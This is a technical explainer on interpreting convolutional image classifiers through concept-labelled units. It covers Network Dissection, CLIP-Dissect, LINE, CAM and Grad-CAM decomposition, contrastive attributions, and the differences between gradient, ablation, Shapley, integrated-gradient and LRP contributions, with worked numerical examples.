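# Explaining individual predictions of a convolutional network with its interpretable units

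## What is a unit, and how does it get a concept label?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that takes in an image and, in its most common use, outputs the class the image most likely belongs to, such as kitchen, runway or sea lion. These networks brought about the breakthrough in image recognition of the early 2010s, and the textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* describes them as still a cornerstone of computer vision, alongside the newer vision transformer. A trained network computes its answer using millions of numbers that no person chose, so the answer comes without a reason. Researchers have found that some of the network's units, which are parts inside it, respond to things people can name, such as snow, beds or wheels. If the names are right, they can help explain a prediction, for example that the network classified a photograph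 as a ski resort largely because its snow unit was very active. Researchers assign these names in a separate labelling procedure after training.

### From an image to a probability

An image enters the network as a grid of colour values. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across it. At each position the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant. The result is a new grid, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the filter. Most networks then replace every negative value with zero.

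A *unit* is one filter together with its output (many papers say "channel" or "neuron"), and the output grid for one image is the unit's *activation map*. A layer has dozens or hundreds of units, and the next layer's filters run over all of their maps at once, so later units can respond to combinations of features that earlier units detected. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) gives edges as typical of the early layers and car headlights as typical of the later ones. The network also shrinks the maps, so a single position in a late map represents a sizeable patch of the image. Training adjusts all the weights together until the final answers are right, without anyone assigning a concept to any unit.

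What happens after the last convolutional layer differs between designs. The simplest version is the one that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the activation of unit $k$ at position $(x,y)$. Then

$$F_k=\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y),\qquad S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,F_k,\qquad P_c=\frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(S_{c'})}.$$

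$F_k$ is the *pooled activation*, one number per unit. Many networks average over positions instead of summing, which only changes the scale. The weight $w_k^c$ links unit $k$ to class $c$, and the weighted sum $S_c$ is the *class score*, or logit. The last formula, the softmax, turns all the class scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The difference between score and probability matters for explanation because a class's probability can rise while its score stays the same. Suppose three classes have scores of 4, 2 and 1. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If only the second score changes, from 2 to 0, the first class rises to about 94%, although the image contains no stronger evidence for it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used class scores for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

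### Explaining one prediction

Simonyan and colleagues also separated two easily confused tasks. The first was to generate an artificial image that maximizes the score of a class. This image gives an idea of what the network has learned about the class in general, but it doesn't explain the score of any particular photograph. The second task was to explain a single prediction. For this they took one photograph and one class and looked for what in the photograph had produced the score.

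The usual tool for explaining an individual prediction is the saliency map, a picture that marks the image regions that mattered most. In the original version, the brightness of each pixel shows how much the class score would change if the same pixel in the photograph changed slightly.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes saliency maps, which show *where* in an image matters to a prediction, from its own method, which shows *what* matters. A saliency map may highlight the lower half of a photograph without showing whether the snow, the slope or the whiteness counted. A labelled unit names a concept, but researchers assign that label once, from the unit's behaviour over thousands of images, and reuse it for every prediction. The label therefore describes how the unit behaves in general, and only the unit's activation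 is specific to the photograph being explained.

### Network Dissection, step by step

At first, people labelled units by looking at the image patches that activated each unit most and writing down what the patches had in common. This is impractical for networks with thousands of units, so *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated it. The method treats each unit as a crude program for outlining objects and scores how well its outlines match ones drawn by people.

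For the outlines they merged several existing data sets into one, which they named Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and eleven colours. Most concepts have pixel-level masks, while scenes and textures apply to whole images. A pixel can belong to several concepts at once, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure for a unit $k$ is then:

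1. Run every Broden image $\mathbf{x}$ through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Gather the unit's activations over all images and positions, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the masks by interpolation and keep the pixels where it reaches $T_k$. This gives a yes-or-no mask $M_k(\mathbf{x})$.
4. For every concept $c$, compare $M_k(\mathbf{x})$ with the human mask $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ by computing the intersection over union (IoU), with both sums running over the data set:

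$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}|M_k(\mathbf{x})\cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}|M_k(\mathbf{x})\cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

5. Keep the concept with the highest IoU as the unit's label, provided that the IoU is above 0.04.

The IoU is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose a unit's masks cover 500 pixels, the masks for "snow" cover 700, and the two share 300. The union is 500 + 700 − 300 = 900 pixels, and the IoU is 300/900, or 0.33. Suppose also that the masks for "white" cover 5,000 pixels, including 450 of the unit's 500. The overlap is larger, but the union is 5,050 pixels, so the IoU is only 0.09. The unit gets the label "snow" because that concept has the higher IoU.

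IoU is therefore lower for a label that is too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that is active on the first three. If we check only whether the active pictures fit the label, we cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", since both fit all three. Nor can we distinguish "pet" from "dog" by checking only whether the pictures that fit the label activate the unit, since every pet and every dog does. The IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels against concepts deliberately made too narrow or too broad, and IoU was one of only five that passed.

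A cut-off of 0.04 is less lax than it looks, partly because a unit's mask holds only the top 0.5% of positions and so cannot fill a large concept. If a concept takes up an eighth of all pixels, a unit that is strongly active only on that concept still has an IoU of at most 0.005/0.125 = 0.04. High values are also rare in practice. The units that Bau, Zhou and colleagues chose to display on the project page for *Network Dissection* have IoUs from about 0.06 to 0.29.

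The 0.5% threshold is also a choice, and it affects the labels. A longer follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), varied it from 0.25% to 4%. At the tight setting, one unit matches paintings and another matches horses, but at loose settings "brown" is the best match for both. A label therefore names the concept that best matches a unit's strongest responses. The class score, however, uses the pooled activation, which sums the whole map, including the moderate values below the threshold. Those moderate values may reflect brown more than horses, but an explanation that uses the label "horse" will attribute them to horses.

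Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels of units in an AlexNet network trained on scenes. People could interpret 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% for automatic labels and 82% for human ones. The method therefore works best on late layers, which are also closest to the class score.

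### The airplane unit

In 2020 Bau and colleagues applied an updated version of the procedure to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The network classifies 53.3% of new photographs correctly, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each with an activation map of 14 by 14 positions.

They loosened the threshold to the top 1% of activations and replaced the human masks with the output of a second network that outlines objects, parts, materials and colours. This let them test the units on the same kind of photograph that the classifier was built for, with 1,825 candidate concepts. However, the second network's masks are less reliable than human ones. Their mean IoU with human masks is only 23.4% on objects, so a unit's score now measures how well it agrees with another network's imperfect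 output.

At the same 4% cut-off, the 512 units matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", matched more than one unit. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 object classes but slightly more parts (25), which is consistent with the idea that the network builds objects out of parts.

Bau and colleagues' main example is unit 150, which matches airplanes with an IoU of 9.0% even though no label in the training data marks an airplane. Five of the 365 scene classes relate to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but not every photograph in them contains an airplane. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, a different collection of photographs with 1,000 object classes, two of which are airliners and warplanes. They classified an image as an airplane if the highest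 value in the unit's map exceeded 23.4. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on airplane images and on all other images, so flipping a coin would get 50%.

A unit with an IoU of only 9% can do this well because the ImageNet test ignores outlines and requires only one high value somewhere on the map. IoU counts pixels, and each position in a 14-by-14 map stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so any outline from the map is rough, and the 1% rule trims it further. The ImageNet test is probably more relevant for explaining a classification, but 85.6% is less impressive than it sounds because airplanes make up only 2 of the 1,000 classes. If the rule were wrong equally often for images with and without airplanes, it would flag about 14% of the images without them, and only about one flagged image in 85 would show an airplane. The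 unit clearly responds to airplanes, but its activity doesn't establish that one is present. A separate test is needed to tell whether the named concept drives the unit in a given image.

### Labels without masks

Masks take a lot of work to draw, and they limit the labels to concepts that someone has outlined. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces them with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that can rate how well any text fits any image. CLIP first rates every image in a collection against every word on a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words. The method then runs the same images through the network under study and records each unit's pooled activation. Finally, it labels each unit with the word whose ratings best match the unit's activations. The best-performing measure of this match uses the 100 images that activate the unit most. It favours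 words that CLIP rates as probable for those images and penalises words that would fit the top images of many other units equally well.

This takes under 4 minutes for five layers of a ResNet-50 (a later and deeper design than VGG-16), while Network Dissection takes more than 4 hours. Oikarinen and Weng measured accuracy on the output layer, where each unit stands for a class and its correct name is known. On a scene classifier, their method found the exact name for 58% of the units they could test, and Network Dissection found it for 44%. Units in earlier layers have no official name to check against. In the researchers' own evaluation of 500 randomly chosen units, the description was a good match for about two in three.

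CLIP-Dissect works with pooled activations, so it ignores where in the image a unit was active. Oikarinen and Weng call this its main weakness, particularly for simple patterns such as textures. The method also depends on how well CLIP represents the subject matter. Using an image collection with no pictures of dogs, it still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units. This is impressive, but it also means that a label can rest on CLIP's associations without a single image of the thing it names.

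A method that chooses labels from a fixed word list can't name a concept that isn't on the list. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to propose new concepts. It starts with a scored list of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five picked at random. In each round, the language model reads the scored list and proposes a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model tries one broader summary of the leading candidates, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the label. For one unit, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the method found "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. On average, 25% of the winning labels were concepts that the language model had proposed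 from outside the starting vocabulary.

On a benchmark that measures how well a unit's activation separates generated pictures of the labelled concept from control images (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), LINE averaged 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect 0.84. These scores should be discounted somewhat, because the measure failed the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues and the benchmark, like LINE itself, relies on an image generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add a check on real photographs, correlating each unit's activation with a separate model's rating of how well the label fits. On this check LINE came first overall, but on both scene classifiers it lost to Describe-and-Dissect, an older method that captions cropped images. All the correlations were tiny, about 0.05 for LINE and 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. LINE seems to be an improvement, but a label from any of these methods predicts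 only a small part of what a unit does across ordinary images. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether models that handle both images and text propose better labels for units when their prompts include contrastive examples.

### What the labelling misses

Zhou and colleagues acknowledged several biases in their Network Dissection method. One is that a unit can only get a label that is in the vocabulary, so a unit that consistently responds to something hard to name, such as the corner of a room, goes unlabelled. The newer methods have largely removed this restriction, at least for subjects that the language and image models handle well, but medical and satellite images remain difficult.

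A unit can also be too specific. Their example is a unit for the leg of a wooden stool. Its mask covers only a small part of what the data set marks as "chair", so its IoU with "chair" stays low and it may miss the cut-off, even though its behaviour is easy to describe. An open vocabulary helps here too, if the method finds the right phrase.

The third bias is harder to repair. Network Dissection examines one unit at a time, so it will not find a group of units that represent a concept jointly. CLIP-Dissect and LINE also work unit by unit. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts (a *polysemantic* unit) is also a problem, because a single best label hides the other concepts, and Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that LINE may pursue only one of them. Still, single units match concepts far better than random mixtures of units do, so labeling them one at a time is a sensible place to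 start. A unit that ends up without a label still has a weight for every class, and its pooled activation still goes into the class score.

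## How are labelled units combined to explain one prediction?

When a network computes a class score as a weighted sum of pooled activations, the sum has one term for each unit. The simplest explanation of a prediction lists the largest terms with their units' labels. Zhou and colleagues proposed this at the end of their 2017 follow-up paper on Network Dissection.

### From units to a ranked list

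For one image, the procedure is:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the pooled activation $x_n$ of every unit $n$ in the last convolutional layer.
2. Pass these numbers to a linear classifier, which gives each class a score $s=\sum_n w_n x_n$. Take the weights $w_n$ of the class with the highest score.
3. Compute $w_n x_n$ for every unit. This is the unit's *contribution* to the score. Rank the units from the largest contribution to the smallest.
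4. Enlarge the activation map of each top-ranked unit to the size of the image, and keep the region where the map is in its top 0.2 (the strongest fifth of its values) for that image.
5. Show each region next to the unit's label.

A unit's contribution to the score is its activation multiplied by its weight, so it is zero if either one is zero. Activations in this layer are never negative, so any nonzero contribution has the same sign as the weight.

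Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a ResNet-152 they had trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365. This architecture already ends in average pooling, so they didn't have to modify it. The photographs came from Action40, which shows people engaged in 40 kinds of action. Since the network had no classes for actions, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on its pooled activations. An SVM's weights are chosen to separate the examples of a class from other examples by the widest possible margin. The explanations therefore concern the SVM's predictions of actions rather than the network's predictions of scenes.

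For a photograph that the SVM correctly classified as "gardening", the top units had the labels "person", "arm", "plate" and "potted plant". For a correct "fishing" photograph, they were "person", "tree", "river" and "water". The fishing list is close to what a person might say, but "plate" is odd in the gardening list. There may have been a plate in the garden, or the unit may respond to other round things, such as flowerpots, in which case its label is too narrow. Showing the highlighted region helps to decide between these possibilities. The paper also explains some misclassified photographs in this way.

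The regions can also mislead because step 4 sets a separate threshold for each image, whereas Network Dissection labels each unit using a single threshold fixed across all images. Suppose this fixed threshold is 10 for the "river" unit, and the unit's map for some photograph peaks at 3. The procedure would still highlight the strongest fifth of the map, as large a region as a strongly activated unit would get, and mark it "river", even though the unit's activation was far below the threshold used to label it.

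### Splitting a heatmap into units

The ranked list is closely related to an older kind of saliency map. Zhou and colleagues had introduced *class activation mapping* (CAM) in their 2015 paper on localization, for networks that end in pooling and a weighted sum. If we write out each $x_n$ as the sum of the unit's activations $f_n(i,j)$ over all positions and swap the order of the two sums, the class score becomes

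$$s=\sum_n w_n\sum_{i,j} f_n(i,j)=\sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\sum_n w_n f_n(i,j)}_{M(i,j)}.$$

$M(i,j)$ is the value of the CAM heatmap at position $(i,j)$. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the units' activation maps, and its values add up to the class score.

The terms $w_n f_n(i,j)$ can be arranged in a table with a row for each unit and a column for each position. Each row adds up to one unit's contribution, $w_n x_n$, and each column adds up to the heatmap's value at one position. Both sets of totals add up to the same score, so the unit explanation splits CAM's single heatmap into one layer per unit, some of them labelled. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) derives CAM with averages instead of sums. The method it introduces extends CAM to other network designs and reduces to CAM here.

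The split recovers information that the heatmap loses. If a "snow" unit adds 2 to the score at some position and a "bed" unit subtracts 2 at the same position, the heatmap shows zero there, just as it would if neither unit were active.

In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues write CAM and the unit explanation in one notation. CAM displays weighted maps, while the unit explanation uses the weights only to rank units and displays each unit's map unweighted. The difference doesn't matter for a unit with a positive weight, because multiplying a map by a positive constant doesn't change which fifth of its positions is strongest. The choice could matter in *FaCT* (2025), which also splits a class score into concept contributions summed over positions, but with weights that depend on the image. *FaCT* found no distinguishable difference between pictures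 of a concept's activation and pictures of its contribution, and shows the activation.

There are also good reasons to measure a unit's share by $w_n x_n$. Setting the unit's activation to zero changes the score by exactly this amount, whatever the other units' activations are. Multiplying the activation by the gradient (the rate at which the score changes with the activation) gives the same number. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that both rules achieve the best possible result on three standard tests of faithfulness when only a weighted sum separates the concepts from the output. One of these tests, deletion, removes the concepts in order of their supposed importance and measures how fast the score falls. The guarantee doesn't hold for networks with further layers above the units,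 and it doesn't ensure that the labels are correct.

### An example with two classes

A contribution to one class score can still give the wrong idea of why the network preferred that class to another. Imagine a network with four units in its last convolutional layer and two classes, "ski resort" and "bedroom". For some photograph, the pooled activations, weights and contributions are:

| Unit | Pooled activation | Weight, ski resort | Contribution, ski resort | Weight, bedroom | Contribution, bedroom | Difference |
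|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 3.9 |
| tree | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| bed | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| (no label) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| **Score** | | | **3.5** | | **0.3** | **3.2** |

The network classifies the photograph as a ski resort, with a softmax probability of 96.1%. The unlabelled unit makes this prediction less likely, even though a list ranked by contribution to "ski resort" would present it as the second most important reason, ahead of "tree". The unit contributes 0.8 to "ski resort" but 1.2 to "bedroom", so it lowers the score for "ski resort" relative to "bedroom" by 0.4. Setting its activation to zero changes the scores to 2.7 for "ski resort" and −0.9 for "bedroom", and raises the probability of "ski resort" to 97.3%.

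The comparison also makes the "bed" unit the strongest evidence against the prediction. The unit contributes only −0.3 to "ski resort", but it adds 0.6 to "bedroom".

### Why only the differences count

The softmax formula implies that the ratio of two class probabilities depends only on the difference between the two scores. For classes $a$ and $b$,

$$\log\frac{P_a}{P_b}=S_a-S_b=\sum_n (w_n^a-w_n^b)\,x_n.$$

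Now add some number $v_n$ to the weight of unit $n$ in *every* class, and do the same for the other units with numbers of their own. Every class score then grows by the same amount, $t=\sum_n v_n x_n$. In the softmax, this multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^t$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c+t}}{\sum_{c'}e^{S_{c'}+t}}=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{S_{c'}}}.$$

The new network gives the same probabilities as the old one for every image, but each contribution has changed from $w_n x_n$ to $(w_n+v_n)x_n$. In the example, subtracting 0.3 from both weights of the unlabelled unit changes them to −0.1 and 0, and the scores to 2.3 and −0.9. The difference between the scores is still 3.2, so the probability is still 96.1%. But the unit's contribution to "ski resort" is now −0.4, which moves it from second place to last. We can't tell from the probabilities which ranking is right, but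 they do determine the difference column, which is the same in both networks.

An activation that raises all class scores equally has no influence on the classification, but an explanation of a single score still counts it as a contribution, as Lerma and Lucas describe in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). Their *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this fact to sabotage saliency maps. They took a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet and added the activations in the upper left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied by ten, to every class score. The predictions were unchanged, but Grad-CAM heatmaps of the class scores now highlighted the upper left corner, whether the picture showed a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training wouldn't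 remove the added term, because it has no effect on the error that training reduces.

Ordinary training is less arbitrary than this deliberate change. Plain gradient descent on the softmax error leaves the sum of a unit's weights over all classes unchanged, and the usual penalty on large weights pulls this sum towards zero. The raw contributions of a normally trained network therefore roughly compare the predicted class with the average of all classes. This comparison is meaningful but often not the interesting one, because with 365 scene classes, most of the average consists of scenes that nobody would confuse with a ski resort. For example, snow distinguishes a ski resort very well from a bedroom but hardly at all from a ski slope.

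One alternative is to compare the prediction with the runner-up, as in the difference column. Another is to compare it with all the other classes at once, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Wang and Wang proposed this for saliency maps in 2022. Applied to units, the contribution to class $a$ becomes

$$\Big(w_n^a-\sum_{b\neq a}\alpha_b\,w_n^b\Big)x_n,\qquad \alpha_b=\frac{e^{S_b}}{\sum_{k\neq a}e^{S_k}}.$$

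The weights $\alpha_b$ add up to one, and with only two classes the formula gives the difference column again.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments. In one, they trained a VGG-16 to distinguish 200 species of birds and selected photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. They then kept only the regions that counted in favour of one of the top two species, according to a Grad-CAM heatmap, and blurred the rest. If the heatmap correctly shows what distinguishes the two, that species should become more likely. When only the top two species were counted, the runner-up's average probability rose from 29% to 46% with the regions from its ordinary heatmap, and to 76% with those from its contrastive heatmap. The ordinary heatmaps of the two species looked much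 alike, while the contrastive ones were almost complementary. The experiment tested image regions rather than units, but the subtraction is the same, and it made a large difference where the network was undecided. Subtracting a plain average of the other classes changed the heatmaps very little.

A third option is to explain the probability itself instead of the score. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, worked out what this does to Grad-CAM. If $E_c$ is the heatmap for the score of class $c$, before the removal of negative values, the heatmap for its probability is

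$$P_c\sum_{k\neq c}P_k\,(E_c-E_k).$$

This again consists of differences between classes, weighted by how likely the other classes are, and it equals the contrastive heatmap multiplied by $P_c(1-P_c)$. This factor shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain. In the ski resort example it is about 0.04, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But for a photograph that a ResNet-18 classified as an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$, Cai found that the heatmap no longer highlighted the animal. Cai therefore adds the heatmap of the raw score back in, which prevents the fading but makes the result depend on arbitrary shifts in the weights again. The weights $\alpha_b$ avoid both problems because they add up to one however certain the network is.

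The argument about softmax doesn't carry over directly to the SVM scores in the Action40 examples. SVMs for many classes are usually trained separately, one to distinguish each class from all the others, with no softmax connecting their scores. Adding the same vector to the weights of every SVM would leave the highest-scoring class unchanged, but it would change which images fall on the positive side of each SVM's boundary. Training therefore does fix each SVM's weights, and the contribution of "person" to "gardening" can be read on its own as evidence for gardening against all the other actions taken together. But "person" is also in the list for "fishing", so to explain why gardening scored higher than fishing, we still have to subtract its contribution to "fishing" from its contribution to "gardening". The difference is only a rough guide, because separate training doesn't put the two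 scores on a common scale.

### What a short list leaves out

An explanation usually lists three or four units, but the last layer of a ResNet-152 has 2,048, and many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested how much this matters for a ResNet-50. The full network's accuracy on ImageNet was 74.0%. It fell to 58.5% when the network used only the ten units with the largest weights for each class, and to 55.2% when it used all the units except those ten. The top ten were thus only slightly more useful than all the units a short list would omit. On a task with ten scene classes, either group alone came close to the full network's accuracy (83.6% and 81.2%, against 83.3%), so the top ten were sufficient there but not necessary. Wong and colleagues ranked units by weight alone. Ranking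 by $w_n x_n$ adapts to the image and may capture more of the score.

They also worked around the problem by retraining the last step with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The ImageNet network then reached 72.2% with only 20 to 30 units per class. The top ten units alone gave 69.8%, and the rest alone gave only 10.8%. A short list of units describes this retrained classifier well, but the retrained classifier is different from the original.

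Negative contributions are also missing, because a ranking from the largest down never reaches them. Grad-CAM similarly sets negative values in the heatmap to zero, on the grounds that they probably belong to other classes. Eriksson and colleagues kept these values, and in all the bird photographs they displayed, the negative areas of the ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps were much larger than the positive ones. Leaving out negative terms also makes percentages hard to interpret. In the ski resort example, the three positive contributions add up to 3.8, or 109% of the score.

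Unlabelled units are easy to leave out of a list meant to name concepts. If we dropped them in the example, the list would consist of "snow" (2.4) and "tree" (0.6), which together make up 3.0 of the 3.5 points. The remaining 0.5 is the sum of 0.8 from the unlabelled unit and −0.3 from "bed", so the net figure understates how much the list omits. A good explanation should therefore state the unexplained remainder, preferably with its positive and negative parts separate. The remainder can be large. Zhou, Sun and colleagues report that it averaged 65.9% for their own method, which uses directions instead of single units, with 660 concepts available to explain the scene classifications of a ResNet-50.

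Most classifiers also add a constant, the *bias*, to each class score, and no unit accounts for it. The bias is the same for every image, so it can't explain why one photograph counts as a ski resort and another doesn't. But it can affect which of two classes scores higher, so a complete comparison includes the difference between their biases. Zhou and colleagues set the biases to zero in their CAM paper and reported little or no effect on accuracy.

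The ranking is also distorted when several units share a label. If five "tree" units contribute 0.5 each, all of them rank below a single "snow" unit with 2.4, although trees contribute 2.5 in total. Because the score is a sum, the contributions of all units with the same label can be added before ranking. *CE-FAM* (2025) also associates each concept with several units. In its example photograph, an older method had listed multiple units for "fish", all pointing to similar regions. Grouping assumes that units with the same label respond to the same thing. However, a unit for treetops and one for tree trunks may both be labelled "tree" and have weights of opposite sign, so it helps to check the separate terms before merging them.

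Even a complete list can attribute a prediction to the wrong concept, because a unit's label describes only its strongest responses. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, removed the units of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the effect on each ImageNet validation image. For units in the last group of layers, the 0.2% of images that activated a unit most accounted for only 2% of its total effect on accuracy and error, and the top 10% accounted for 39%. One of these units, number 136, responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Labelling it "snow" would therefore add snow to the explanation of a photograph of a dog.

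## How is a unit's contribution measured when the output is not a simple sum?

The product $w_n x_n$ measures a unit's contribution only if the unit's pooled activation goes straight into a weighted sum. In VGG-16, the network with the airplane unit, three more layers lead from the last convolutional units to the class scores, and two of them replace negative values with zero. A ResNet has the same problem for every unit below its last convolutional layer. These units have many outgoing weights, none of which leads directly to a class, and each unit's effect depends on the others' activations. For instance, if a later neuron's inputs already add up to a negative number, a unit that lowers the sum further changes nothing, though the same unit might decide the outcome in another photograph.

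Researchers have proposed several definitions of a unit's contribution. The five below all reduce to $w_n x_n$ when the output is a weighted sum and the baseline is zero, but for other outputs they can differ even on whether a unit contributed at all.

### Five definitions

Let $a=(a_1,\dots,a_N)$ be the activations of the units in one layer for one photograph, and let $F(a)$ be the class score that the rest of the network computes from them. The baseline $a'$ is the set of activations we compare against, for now all zeros. To keep the formulas short, we give each unit a single activation. With full activation maps, we sum a unit's gradient-based scores over all positions, while ablation replaces the unit's whole map at once.

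The cheapest definition puts the gradient where the weight used to be:

$$\text{activation times gradient}=a_n\,\frac{\partial F(a)}{\partial a_n}.$$

One backward pass through the network gives this number for every unit. Single-unit ablation instead sets one unit to its baseline, leaves the others alone and runs the rest of the network again:

$$\text{ablation}=F(a)-F(a_1,\dots,a'_n,\dots,a_N).$$

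In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) define a unit's marginal contribution as the size of the change in the score when the unit's activation is set to zero. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the network for each unit, so they estimate it by the size of activation times gradient. The estimate assumes that the score would keep changing at its current rate until the activation reached zero.

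Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. They applied the method to pixels, but it works for units too:

$$\text{integrated gradients}=(a_n-a'_n)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)}{\partial a_n}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the activations move together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. The formula averages the gradient along this line. The contributions add up to $F(a)-F(a')$, a property called *completeness*. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

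The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Start with all units at the baseline and switch them to their actual activations one at a time, in random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score rises when its turn comes:

$$\phi_n=\sum_{C}\frac{|C|!\,(N-|C|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[F(C\cup\{n\})-F(C)\big].$$

The sum runs over every group $C$ of other units, and $F(C)$ is the score when only the units in $C$ have their actual activations. These contributions are also complete. But there are $2^{N-1}$ such groups, a number with 154 digits for the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, so we can only approximate the Shapley values.

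Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and hands the class score back, layer by layer. In the notation of Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, neuron $j$ has received $z_{ij}=a_i w_{ij}$ from neuron $i$, and $z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}$ in total. It returns its relevance $R_j$ in the same proportions:

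$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 back to the second.

### Two units, two functions

Suppose the score for "dog" depends on two units, one for snouts and one for floppy ears, and both have an activation of 1. We can compare two ways the network might combine them.

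With $\min(1,\,a_1+a_2)$, either unit is enough. The score reaches 1 as soon as the activations add up to 1, and more activation makes no difference. With $\max(0,\,a_1+a_2-1)$, the network needs both units, since neither produces any score by itself. Both functions are 1 for this photograph and 0 at the zero baseline, but the contributions are different:

| Definition | Each unit's share, either is enough | Each unit's share, both needed | Question it answers |
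|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 1 | How fast does the score change if this activation changes by a small percentage? |
| Single-unit ablation | 0 | 1 | How much of the score would disappear without this unit, if the others stayed as they are? |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does this unit add on average when units switch on in random order? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much of the rise is due to this unit when all units rise together from the baseline? |

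When either unit is enough, the activations add up to 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is 0. Ablation also gives 0, because removing one unit leaves a sum of 1, which still gives the full score. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the units can be added. The first unit raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each unit gets 0.5. Integrated gradients also gives each unit 0.5, because the gradient is 1 until both activations reach 0.5 and 0 for the remaining half of the path.

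When the network needs both units, the score is still rising at $a_1=a_2=1$, so the gradient for each unit is 1. Removing either unit lowers the score to 0, so ablation also gives each unit 1. Both methods therefore assign the two units a total of 2, double the actual output. In the Shapley calculation, the unit added first contributes 0 and the unit added second contributes 1, so each unit gets 0.5 when averaged over the two orders. Integrated gradients also gives each unit 0.5, because the gradient is 0 along the first half of the path and 1 along the second.

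Each of these numbers is correct, but they measure different things. Ablation measures how the output changes when the ear unit is removed, so its value of 0 is correct in the first case. That value doesn't show that ears played no part in the prediction. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same capped function to argue that gradients and ablation both miss features whose effect has levelled off.

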